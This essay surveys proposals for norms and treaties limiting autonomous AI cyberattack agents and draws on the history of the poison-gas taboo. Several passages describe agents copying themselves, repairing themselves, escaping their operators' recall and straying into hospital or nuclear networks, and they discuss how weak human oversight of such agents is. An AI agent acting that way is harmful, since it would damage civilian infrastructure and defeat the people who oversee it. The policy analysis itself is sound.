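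None of this gives the great powers a reason to want a ban on attack agents today. Mazanec is convincing about their present interests, but less so when he projects those interests decades ahead.

### Why weaker states would want attack agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue less from history than from the weapon's advantages. Cyber capabilities are easy to deny and fairly cheap, and they give small powers leverage out of proportion to their size. A country that could never match a rival's air force might still threaten its electricity, fuel and water.

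Dubber and Lazar add a use that is specific to autonomy, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate on its own if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the network. It would appeal most to governments that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect states to field such agents as soon as they can, even before testing them fully, because each state fears that others will field them first.

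Dubber and Lazar think a ban would not stop this. Code spreads in ways that enriched uranium does not, and inspection is difficult because, as Król noted, a digital weapon works only while it stays hidden. Cautious states would obey the ban while rogue states and criminals carried on, and defenders might relax. Dubber and Lazar would rather slow the spread of the technology, invest in AI defenses, and make sure people can still run water and power systems by hand.

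Being cheap isn't enough for a weapon to defeat a norm against it, as poison gas shows. Deniability and leverage are more serious obstacles, but an attacker seldom gets the full benefit of both. To coerce a rival, a government has to let the rival know who is making the threat. A dead hand, which retaliates automatically, deters nobody if it is secret, and a state that advertises one exposes itself to condemnation. A state that secretly sabotages a pipeline keeps its deniability but gains less leverage. A norm would therefore restrain open threats more than secret attacks.

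Dubber and Lazar also give governments a selfish reason for restraint, although they don't present it as one. They warn that an agent could copy itself across the internet, split its parts among many machines, and repair itself when defenders removed some of them. Its owner might be unable to recall it. WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. A government has good reason to fear an adaptable version that it built itself, and in Mazanec's theory, norms start from shared fears of this kind. This fear would most naturally support a rule against self-replicating agents, which is much narrower than a taboo on autonomous attack.

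They themselves recommend narrower norms of this sort. They advise governments never to give attack agents to proxies, and researchers to think hard before publishing models that can run an attack from end to end. They give no example of a norm making defenders complacent, and armies that renounced gas still issue gas masks.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg make the more political argument that Beijing favors AI arms control because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips, and because it plans to cheat. They expect that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies escaped it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They also point out that China's premier proposed a world body for AI cooperation in July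 2025, a few months before Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign.

They also object on technical grounds, calling it a "category error" to treat a general-purpose technology like AI as a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. (An endnote says that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from ideas that came up in conversation with one of the two.) They argue that sharing the technology under international supervision could make things worse, citing Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear expertise, some of which ended up in weapons programs.

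Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and to go as fast as possible itself.

Most of this is an argument against treaties that limit what states may possess. A nonuse norm doesn't require anyone to count models, and states have cheated on possession without going on to use the weapon. The Soviet Union built an enormous illegal biological arsenal but is not known to have used it in war. Nazi Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and held nerve gas, but did not use the gas on the battlefield. These cases are only limited evidence that a cyber norm would hold, because a state can also hide, or at least dispute, its use of a cyberweapon.

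China's motives also don't settle whether a taboo will form. If China wants limits because it is behind, it resembles Russia at The Hague in 1899, and Mazanec's theory would lead one to expect selfish sponsors. Washington would be right to distrust a Chinese proposal that slowed only American companies, but it could still test a rule on use that bound both armies equally.

The alternative also has a time limit. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs will last five to ten years, and think ten is achievable only with much stricter enforcement. They report that Chinese buyers already get around the controls, for instance by seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If the lead runs out, the United States would face an equal rival with no norm in place, after years of showing that it saw no need for one.

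### Persistent engagement

Since 2018 the US military has worked from a theory that constant hacking is the normal condition of cyberspace. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed it, and US Cyber Command calls its version "persistent engagement". *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller and Harknett 2018) starts from the fact that networks constantly connect every state to its rivals. It argues that threats of retaliation may deter an attack that amounts to war, but most hacking falls well short of that, and a state that waits for a worse attack loses ground. The state therefore has to keep finding its rivals' weaknesses, fixing its own, and disrupting hostile operations near their source.

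In 2020, Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot, then the world's largest network of hijacked computers, to protect the US election. Trickbot's operators rebuilt their control system within two months. Fischerkeller sees this as a reason to replace single operations with continuous campaigns.

The theory allows for norms, but not for making them in the usual way, by declaration. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that declarations attract only like-minded states and that adversaries reject or ignore them. They prefer what the economist Thomas Schelling called tacit bargaining. Each side behaves in a recognizable pattern, the other works out which limits it is observing, and over time the two may settle on boundaries without discussing them. In their view, rivals already conduct an "agreed competition" below the threshold of war, and a formal agreement might come later.

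Tacit limits could hardly produce a taboo, because a taboo depends on open condemnation and tacit limits can develop almost entirely in secret. They last as long as each side finds them worth keeping. Fischerkeller thinks open condemnation has failed and may even be destabilizing, since publicity pressures leaders to respond.

Eight years of practice offer little support for the theory's promise of stability. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) find no obvious reduction in hostile activity since 2018 and say the consequences of attacks keep getting worse. Cyber commanders report dozens of operations to Congress but no case in which an adversary backed down. Attacks might have been worse without these operations, and Healey and Snyder accept that the operations may have curbed some. But the theory has no agreed test of failure, so its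 supporters can always respond to a bad year by calling for more operations of the same kind.

Healey and Snyder also doubt that the rivals are bargaining over the same thing. Vladimir Putin wants to destabilize the West, Xi Jinping wants foreign technology and a credible threat to American infrastructure, and Washington is reluctant to give up its lead. Each regards its own moves as acceptable and the other side's as treachery. US intelligence agencies concluded that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and for the Olympic doping scandal. Americans saw the interference as unprovoked aggression.

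The two camps even disagree about what happened with China. Fischerkeller and Harknett treat the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial spying as a failure, because Chinese theft continued. Healey and Snyder credit sustained American political pressure with one of the steepest drops in hostile activity on record. Both could be right if the spying fell and later rose again. A 2022 Atlantic Council paper takes a middle position, that tacit interaction can't produce common rules without active diplomacy.

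Autonomous agents strengthen the case for that diplomacy. Schelling's method works only if each side can interpret the other's moves as deliberate. Suppose an agent sent to spy on a foreign ministry breaks into a hospital network because that was the easiest route to the ministry. The victim can't tell whether the attacking government intended the hospital break-in or the agent chose that route without being told to. The attacking government may not know either until someone reads the logs. Governments that deploy such agents would need to tell each other explicitly which limits they intend to keep.

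## The case for limits on targets and on unsupervised use

Governments have to choose limits for their agents before they can tell each other which ones the agents will keep. People who hold the middle view would choose the limits that burden states least. They agree with the pessimists that no great power will give up autonomous attack agents, but they think governments could keep the agents away from the most dangerous targets and make a person responsible for the riskiest operations.

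### The IAPS guardrails

In Just Security, Jam Kraprayoon and Shaun Ee of IAPS argue for limits on targets and on unsupervised use. They doubt that a ban could overcome the strategic incentives, and they note that attempts at "cyber arms control" have made little progress. One incentive is that agents save labor. They cite Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyberattacks became much cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, as Russia used up its initial technical resources. Agents would ease such shortages, so an army preparing for a long war has good reason to want them.

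Instead of a ban, Kraprayoon and Ee propose three guardrails:

- States would commit not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces.
- States would affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply equally to agents.
- In the United States, high-risk operations would need executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment, much as covert operations already do.

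The nuclear commitment probably has the best chance, because each side would be protecting itself. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable its missiles. Kraprayoon and Ee argue that cyberattacks between rivals have rarely escalated partly because human operators could pause, redirect or abort them. An agent that spread too far could start a crisis before anyone could explain.

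Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An agent sent to disrupt an army's communications might break the rule without recognizing that it had entered a system nuclear forces also use. Governments could prevent this by telling rivals which systems to avoid, but no military wants to reveal how its nuclear command is laid out.

The infrastructure guardrail would require very little that is new. UN members would only have to confirm that their norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure covers software that chooses its own route. This meets Mazanec's condition that campaigners graft a new norm onto an old one, but it also carries over any weakness in the old norm. The word "intentionally" is a particular problem, because a government whose software agent entered a hospital network without being directed there could say, perhaps truthfully,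 that it never meant to harm the hospital.

Senior authorization is a weak human-control rule. In the example of the officer whose agent blacks out a region, a president's signature on the original order would have satisfied the rule, even if nobody approved the final step. The signature does make it hard for a senior person to blame a subordinate or the software afterwards. But Kraprayoon and Ee propose senior authorization as an American procedure, and other governments would never see the classified paperwork.

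Washington could at least publish the procedure without publishing the orders, as it has done for physical weapons. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review many such systems before the military develops or fields them, but it excludes cyber capabilities.

None of the three guardrails would stop a state from using agents to spy or to attack ordinary military targets. Much of their appeal is that governments could accept all of them and change little of what their hackers do now.

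### A pact between Washington and Beijing

Brianna Rosen and Kraprayoon made the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026. The opening of their article, which appears in QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), describes a limit that states never had to negotiate. Serious intrusions used to require months of reconnaissance, and intruders then had to weigh the value of staying in a network against the risk of exposure, which constrained even the most aggressive countries. Agents already do in minutes what takes experts hours, and Rosen and Kraprayoon warn that agents could soon lie dormant across whole sectors before deleting enough data to halt much of an economy. If scarce labor no longer constrains states, they need another reason to limit their attacks.

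According to Lara Notes' *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an automated summary, the article proposes a US-China pact on autonomous attacks against critical infrastructure, along with incident reporting and crisis-management tools. The summary adds that criminals would not comply. The announcement by the think tank IAPS, *In Foreign Affairs*, mentions "new international norms" but no pact.

A pact in those terms would be narrower than a means rule or a target rule, because only an attack that was both autonomous and aimed at infrastructure would break it. Human hackers could still black out a city without breaking the pact, and an autonomous agent could still disable a radar station.

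A promise not to attack power grids at all would protect more people than a promise not to attack them with unsupervised agents. But the United States and China probably both want to keep the option of attacking infrastructure in a war, and Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks suggests that China does. Giving up only unsupervised attacks would be easier for them, and both have reason to fear an agent that spreads beyond its target.

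Limiting the pact to the United States and China has a similar logic. Both are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and two governments can bargain more easily than 193. But the pact would leave out Russia and the criminals.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as infrastructure. The American government recognizes sixteen critical sectors, and one of them includes casinos and shopping centers. A promise covering all sixteen would be hard to keep and hard to take seriously. A list limited to hospitals, water and electricity would be easier to remember in a crisis.

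### Why conspicuous limits hold

The best theoretical support for a short list comes from Thomas Schelling, who developed the idea of tacit bargaining that persistent engagement draws on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose these answers because they expected the other person to choose them too, even though neither was better in practice than the alternatives.

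Schelling thought that enemies find limits in a similar way. During the Korean War, the United States refrained from bombing Chinese territory across the Yalu River and from using nuclear weapons. Both sides could recognize the river as a stopping place. If American bombers had crossed it and stopped twenty miles beyond, Chinese commanders would have had no particular reason to expect them to go no farther. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he applied the same reasoning to poison gas. "No gas" is a simple rule because it avoids arguments about how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances.

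This supports only part of the middle view. A rule that puts all hospitals or all nuclear command systems off limits is conspicuous in Schelling's sense. But a rule that permits some autonomous attacks, with some supervision, on some kinds of infrastructure looks a lot like "some gas". The phrase "high-risk operations" is even worse, because each government would decide for itself which operations qualify.

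Narrow rules are easier to agree on mainly because states give up little by accepting them, but Schelling's argument is about which rules survive once a conflict starts. A narrow rule with an unclear boundary might attract many signatures and then fail when somebody tests it. His argument also gives the optimists some support, since "no autonomous attacks" is as simple to state as "no gas".

### Where autonomy begins

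The simplicity is misleading, though, because nobody outside the operation can see whether it was autonomous. The Yalu River is on every map and doctors can recognize gas injuries, but an agent and a skilled human team may break into a network through the same flaw, steal the same password and leave much the same traces.

Even people who know exactly what happened in an operation could disagree about whether it was autonomous. *Tipping the Scales* defines an agent as an AI system with "a degree of autonomy" in pursuing a goal. That definition is sensible for researchers but too loose to serve as a boundary. In the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation against roughly thirty targets, according to Just Security. That percentage alone doesn't settle whether the operation was autonomous, because the answer also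 depends on what the people involved did. If they chose the targets and approved each theft of data, Beijing could call the operation supervised. If they mostly restarted the software when it got stuck, almost anyone else would call it autonomous.

Supervision can be defined just as loosely. Militaries distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. One officer watching thirty intrusions at once is on the loop, but may not notice a mistake until the damage is done. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an emerging environment in which AI systems interact and compete at machine speed, often with limited human oversight.

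Close supervision also raises an attacker's risk of getting caught, because defenders might detect or trace any message between an agent and its operator. The attackers most anxious to stay hidden therefore have the strongest reason to cut contact. A strict human-control rule would require spies and saboteurs to accept the added risk.

Supporters of the middle view have two decent replies. First, a rule that only limits targets avoids the problem because it applies regardless of the method. Second, a human-control rule can do some good even if other states can't check compliance, because a government that worries about losing control of its own agent has a selfish reason to keep an officer watching and a working off switch. That would make the rule a useful safety practice but a weak norm, since other states cannot condemn a breach they never discover.

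### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have already accepted one rule on human control, though neither can check whether the other follows it. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it.

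The statement draws the kind of clear line that Schelling favored, and both governments gave up little by making it, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine order a nuclear strike. But the statement doesn't cover cyber operations. An AI agent could break into a nuclear command network, and even disable part of it, without deciding to use a nuclear weapon.

In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications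 between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

These arrangements don't limit anyone's use of AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. The announcements don't say whether a cyberattack by an AI agent counts as an incident. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said each government should be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An attack agent that escaped its operators would seem to fit that description. But public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government that used the channel to warn about a runaway agent might also have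 to admit what it had sent the agent to do.

The understanding closest to a general human-control rule followed on November 19, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but it is also the least documented. The main account is from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which is a much broader commitment, and then that no major operation should be "launched" without a human, which is narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes all three versions.

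China Military's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is compatible with what Bessent described but is not a commitment. Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

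Neither account says that the understanding covers cyber operations. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent brings up cyberattacks only to argue that American labs must stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. Most state hacking would fall outside the understanding on any natural reading, because stealing files is not a major military action and civilian intelligence agencies and contractors do much of the stealing. The Army agent planned under ECHOTRIBBLE, which would find and disable a particular target inside a foreign network, might not count as "major" either.

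A blackout affecting two million people would probably count. But if the rule applies only to the launch, an officer could comply by giving one general order and not supervising what followed. To restrain autonomous cyberattacks, the two governments would need to say that "military actions" include network attacks and that a human must approve the damaging step.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader group of countries to endorse human control of AI. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The only official account is *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, and no other government has yet accepted the aim it describes.

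The compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

These principles mostly concern AI companies, and none of them mentions state cyber operations. The last one might support limits on who gets attack tools, but few governments consider their own hackers bad actors. The principle about intervening would require an off switch, which matters when an agent strays from its instructions but would not stop a military from ordering an agent to attack a power station.

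The announcement does refer to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and says that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. In response, Burnham ordered reviews of government defenses and promised tougher security rules, but he did not propose a rule against such attacks.

The compact will face opposition even in its present form. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Adding a limit on military hacking would make American support even less likely.

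### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference in Geneva showed how hard it can be to negotiate a human-control rule. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed talks on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

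ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

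The conference suggests that governments may reject a human-control rule even though it is milder than a ban. The weapons under discussion are drones and other machines that kill people, for which the moral case is easier to make than for software. If the countries that build these machines won't bind themselves to keep a person in control of killing, they seem unlikely to accept the same rule for an agent that deletes files.

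The failure was partly procedural. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A pact between the United States and China would need only two willing governments. Activists said most countries at the conference supported work toward a treaty, and those countries could negotiate one elsewhere, as opponents of land mines did in the 1990s. But a treaty without Russia or the United States would leave out states whose participation matters most to any norm on cyberattacks.

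Requiring consensus has not always prevented agreement, either. The same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, when armies had little use for the weapon. Biden and Xi likewise found it easy to promise human control over nuclear launches, which neither wanted to automate. But governments want autonomous drones, and they want attack agents for similar reasons. The middle view therefore has the best prospects where it would have states give up attacks they already have reason to avoid, such as a strike on a rival's nuclear command. Requiring a person to approve each damaging step in an ordinary military cyberattack would be closer to what the major powers have just declined to accept for drones.

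## Why states stopped using chemical weapons

Poison gas is the best evidence that armies can give up a weapon they want. Between 1915 and 1918 every major army in Europe used it, and most governments expected to face it again in the next war. In the Second World War, the same armies kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other.

The lesson for autonomous cyberattacks depends on why states stopped using chemical weapons. If they feared retaliation, a norm against autonomous cyberattacks will hold only if victims can identify their attackers. If they stopped because gas was not much use, the precedent offers little reason to expect a similar norm, because autonomous cyberattacks are very useful. If they stopped because diplomats and campaigners had stigmatized chemical weapons, others might be able to stigmatize autonomous cyberattacks too.

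### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The earliest recorded rule against poison in war is in the Manusmriti, a Hindu legal text from more than 2,000 years ago, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's online course *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. The 1899 Hague conference banned poison in general, and in a separate declaration the signatories promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. That declaration, ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, applied only to wars among the signatories and stopped applying if a non-signatory joined the war.

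When delegates at the 1899 Hague conference banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, no army had such shells yet. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 chapter on the chemical and nuclear taboos, that delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't expect it to matter.

The declaration's wording also left a gap, because it covered only projectiles. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders in their trenches and let the wind carry chlorine over the French lines. They had fired no projectiles, so they could claim to have respected the declaration. Both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. The declaration had lapsed by April 1917 at the latest, because the United States, which had never signed it, entered the war that month. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, around one percent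 of the war's military dead, and injured roughly a million.

*Persistent Fire*, a US National Defense University book on the ethics of the First World War, notes that most people already called chemical weapons immoral on the eve of the war. That disapproval and a treaty did not stop armies that thought gas might break the deadlock in the trenches.

### From Washington to Geneva

After the First World War, the promoters of gas did the most to make people afraid of it. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime cuts, so both described future gas attacks in terrifying detail. Opponents of gas described the same horrors, so hardly anyone corrected the exaggerations. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. They doubt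 that it would have reached the diplomatic agenda without this campaign, which was meant to bring in more money for gas but revived efforts to ban it.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised delegates to adopt a target rule, which would treat gas like any other weapon and forbid it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, disregarded the experts and proposed a means rule, an absolute ban on using gas first. He would have settled for the weaker version if he had met stiff opposition, but the other delegations accepted the ban. They thought it merely repeated the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles, which had already forbidden gas to Germany, and it left them free to prepare for gas warfare.

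The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol banned the use of poisonous gases in war, however they were delivered, and also banned the use of bacteriological weapons. It did not ban making or storing gas. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations. They kept the right to use gas against countries outside the protocol and against any enemy that used it first, so in effect they had promised only not to start gas warfare with one another.

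The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups helped block the 1925 Geneva Protocol in the Senate, and the United States did not join it until 1975.

### Restraint in war, then disarmament

The protocol's early record was poor. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. When Britain and Germany went to war in 1939, they exchanged pledges not to use gas first. Each expected the other to break its word, but neither did. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its death camps, yet even in defeat it did not use gas against Allied armies or cities.

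The next big legal step, a full ban, took decades. Negotiations sped up after the United States proposed a draft in 1984, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran made them more urgent. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they comply. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents. In July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all of it, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning. The convention has 193 parties.

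The Chemical Weapons Convention had to account for chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but was also used as a weapon at Ypres. The convention therefore covers any toxic chemical unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that suits that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion, and The Trench, a research site on chemical and biological disarmament, traces it to a draft treaty from the early 1930s. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to treating a general-purpose technology as a weapon is therefore too sweeping, although chemicals have the advantage that an inspector can compare a factory's chlorine with its needs.

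The main powers had gone almost eighty years without using gas on one another by the time the inspectors started work. Inspections therefore cannot have created the taboo, though they may help to maintain it. This gives some support to Król's idea of starting with a norm and leaving verification aside.

### Fear of retaliation

The simplest explanation for restraint in the Second World War is that each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. This fits much of the evidence. Italy and Japan used gas on people who could not retaliate with it, while Britain and Germany, which both could, did not use it on each other. Germany alone had nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, but its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too.

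States sometimes held back from using gas even when they had little reason to fear retaliation, so that fear can't be the whole explanation. The clearest case is the Pacific war. By 1944 American forces had little to fear from Japanese gas, and they were losing many men to Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" (quoted in Price 2013, *The World's Red Line*). But President Roosevelt disliked gas and had ruled out using it first, and soldiers burned the defenders out with flamethrowers instead.

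Price and Tannenwald list other wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, and France's wars in Indochina and Algeria. They also list Vietnam, a less clear example because the United States sprayed herbicides and used tear gas there. Price does not count the herbicides as chemical weapons because the banned category covers chemicals that harm people or animals through their toxicity. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, by contrast, describes American conduct in Vietnam as systematic use of chemical weapons.

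Deterrence also doesn't fully explain why Britain and Germany didn't use gas against each other in the Second World War. They feared each other's bombers at least as much as each other's gas, but they still bombed each other's cities. Something had already led both sides to treat the use of gas as a distinct limit, and fear of retaliation could then help keep them from crossing it.

### Was gas useful?

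Gas drifts with the wind, clogs supply lines and slows the army that uses it. Skeptics conclude that armies gave up something they hardly needed. Germany's restraint in the first years of World War II supports this view. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, lists practical reasons for it besides the fear of Allied retaliation. Many of the newest agents were not yet in a form the army could deliver, raw materials were running short, and Germany was winning without gas.

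The argument is weaker for the period after Germany began to lose. Price thinks gas could have been decisive against the Allied landings in Normandy. British officers who tested gas sprays in December 1939 reported they had "a potential weapon of great value". Waitt wanted to use gas in the Pacific caves for purely military reasons, which also counts against the argument.

An army's opinion of a weapon also depends partly on how much work it has put into the weapon. Most weapons are clumsy at first and improve as soldiers train with them and engineers refine them. Price argues that legal and political opposition interrupted this process for gas. If he is right, the taboo caused some of the uselessness that supposedly explains it.

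Cyberattack agents, by contrast, are improving quickly, so a norm that depended on armies finding them useless would take a long time to form.

### Price's account: politics and luck

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that gas was not so cruel that a ban was inevitable. Many people who had faced it did not think it was especially cruel. The strategist B.H. Liddell Hart, himself a gas casualty, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, declared in 1926 that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". In Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, the soldiers find tanks more horrifying than gas.

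Price argues that gas was treated differently from other weapons because a law against it already existed. People argued over gas even when it hit only soldiers, whereas they objected to shells and bombs when these hit civilians or the wounded. The Hague delegates had created that difference almost by accident, and later diplomats could present each new ban as a restatement of the last.

Nonuse then strengthened the norm, whatever had caused it. Civilians got used to bombing but never to gas, which still seemed strange and new decades after its introduction. When US senators debated Saddam Hussein's chemical attacks in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not used gas in war. Price accepts that Hitler held back largely because he feared retaliation, but later politicians remembered only that he had held back.

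Luck mattered too. Britain might have used gas on its own beaches if Germany had invaded. Roosevelt, who personally disliked gas, died in April 1945, and Harry Truman does not seem to have shared that dislike. If the Pacific campaign had lasted another year or two, the United States might have used gas, and then nobody could have cited the Second World War as a precedent for restraint.

If Price is right, we would expect leaders to sometimes refuse gas even when it would be useful and safe, as Roosevelt did, and those who use it to find it increasingly hard to defend. The second pattern is visible over time. In 1915 Germany argued openly that gas was no crueler than blowing men apart with artillery, but Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s made no such argument. In an interview for *Rules of Engagement*, a BackStory history program, Price says states that would not admit to using gas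 reinforced the idea that using it was aberrant.

Ethiopia is the hardest case for the view that a taboo restrained states, because Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol and used gas there anyway. Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo had always depended partly on which countries counted as "civilized". The Italians said that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of that status. An American senator, David Reed, had complained in the ratification debate that the protocol would stop the United States from using gas against "the next savage race" it fought. Many Europeans thought that different rules applied to colonial wars and wars in Europe.

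This is plausible, but the people whom Europeans called uncivilized were mostly the same people who had no gas. The use of gas in Ethiopia therefore cannot show whether the reason was prejudice or the lack of any threat of retaliation. An explanation that relies so much on luck is also hard to disprove. Price's evidence is stronger on how gas became a separate category than on why states chose to use it or not in each war.

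### Legro's account: what armies liked

Jeffrey Legro compared the limit on using gas with two limits that failed. Between the world wars, governments singled out three methods as illegitimate: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians. Britain and Germany entered the war in 1939 wanting to respect all three limits. The limit on gas lasted, but within about a year submarines were sinking merchant ships without restriction and British bombers had attacked Berlin.

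*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) examines accidents because they give each side an excuse to escalate. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, although Hitler had ordered his captains to obey the rules of submarine warfare. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, which German submariners then cited as grounds for dropping the rules. In August 1940, German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and Winston Churchill responded by sending bombers to Berlin.

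Accidents with gas were at least as serious, and both militaries worked to smother them:

- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In December 1943 a German bomb hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Some 1,000 civilians died in the raid, along with soldiers, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies covered up the cause.
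- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

Legro attributes the difference to military culture, an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping at every opportunity. The Royal Air Force had organized itself around bombing, and its longtime chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that bombing's effect on enemy morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. No leading service in either country was similarly committed to gas. British officers disliked having civilian chemists on the battlefield, and German officers wanted fast armored advances, which gas would have slowed.

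Legro compares his military-culture theory with three rivals on seven British and German cases. One rival attributes escalation to the confusion of battle, another to fear of being struck first, and the third to a general tendency of armed forces to escalate. His theory correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and no rival does so in more than three. That is impressive, but Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes himself, and all seven cases come from two countries in one war.

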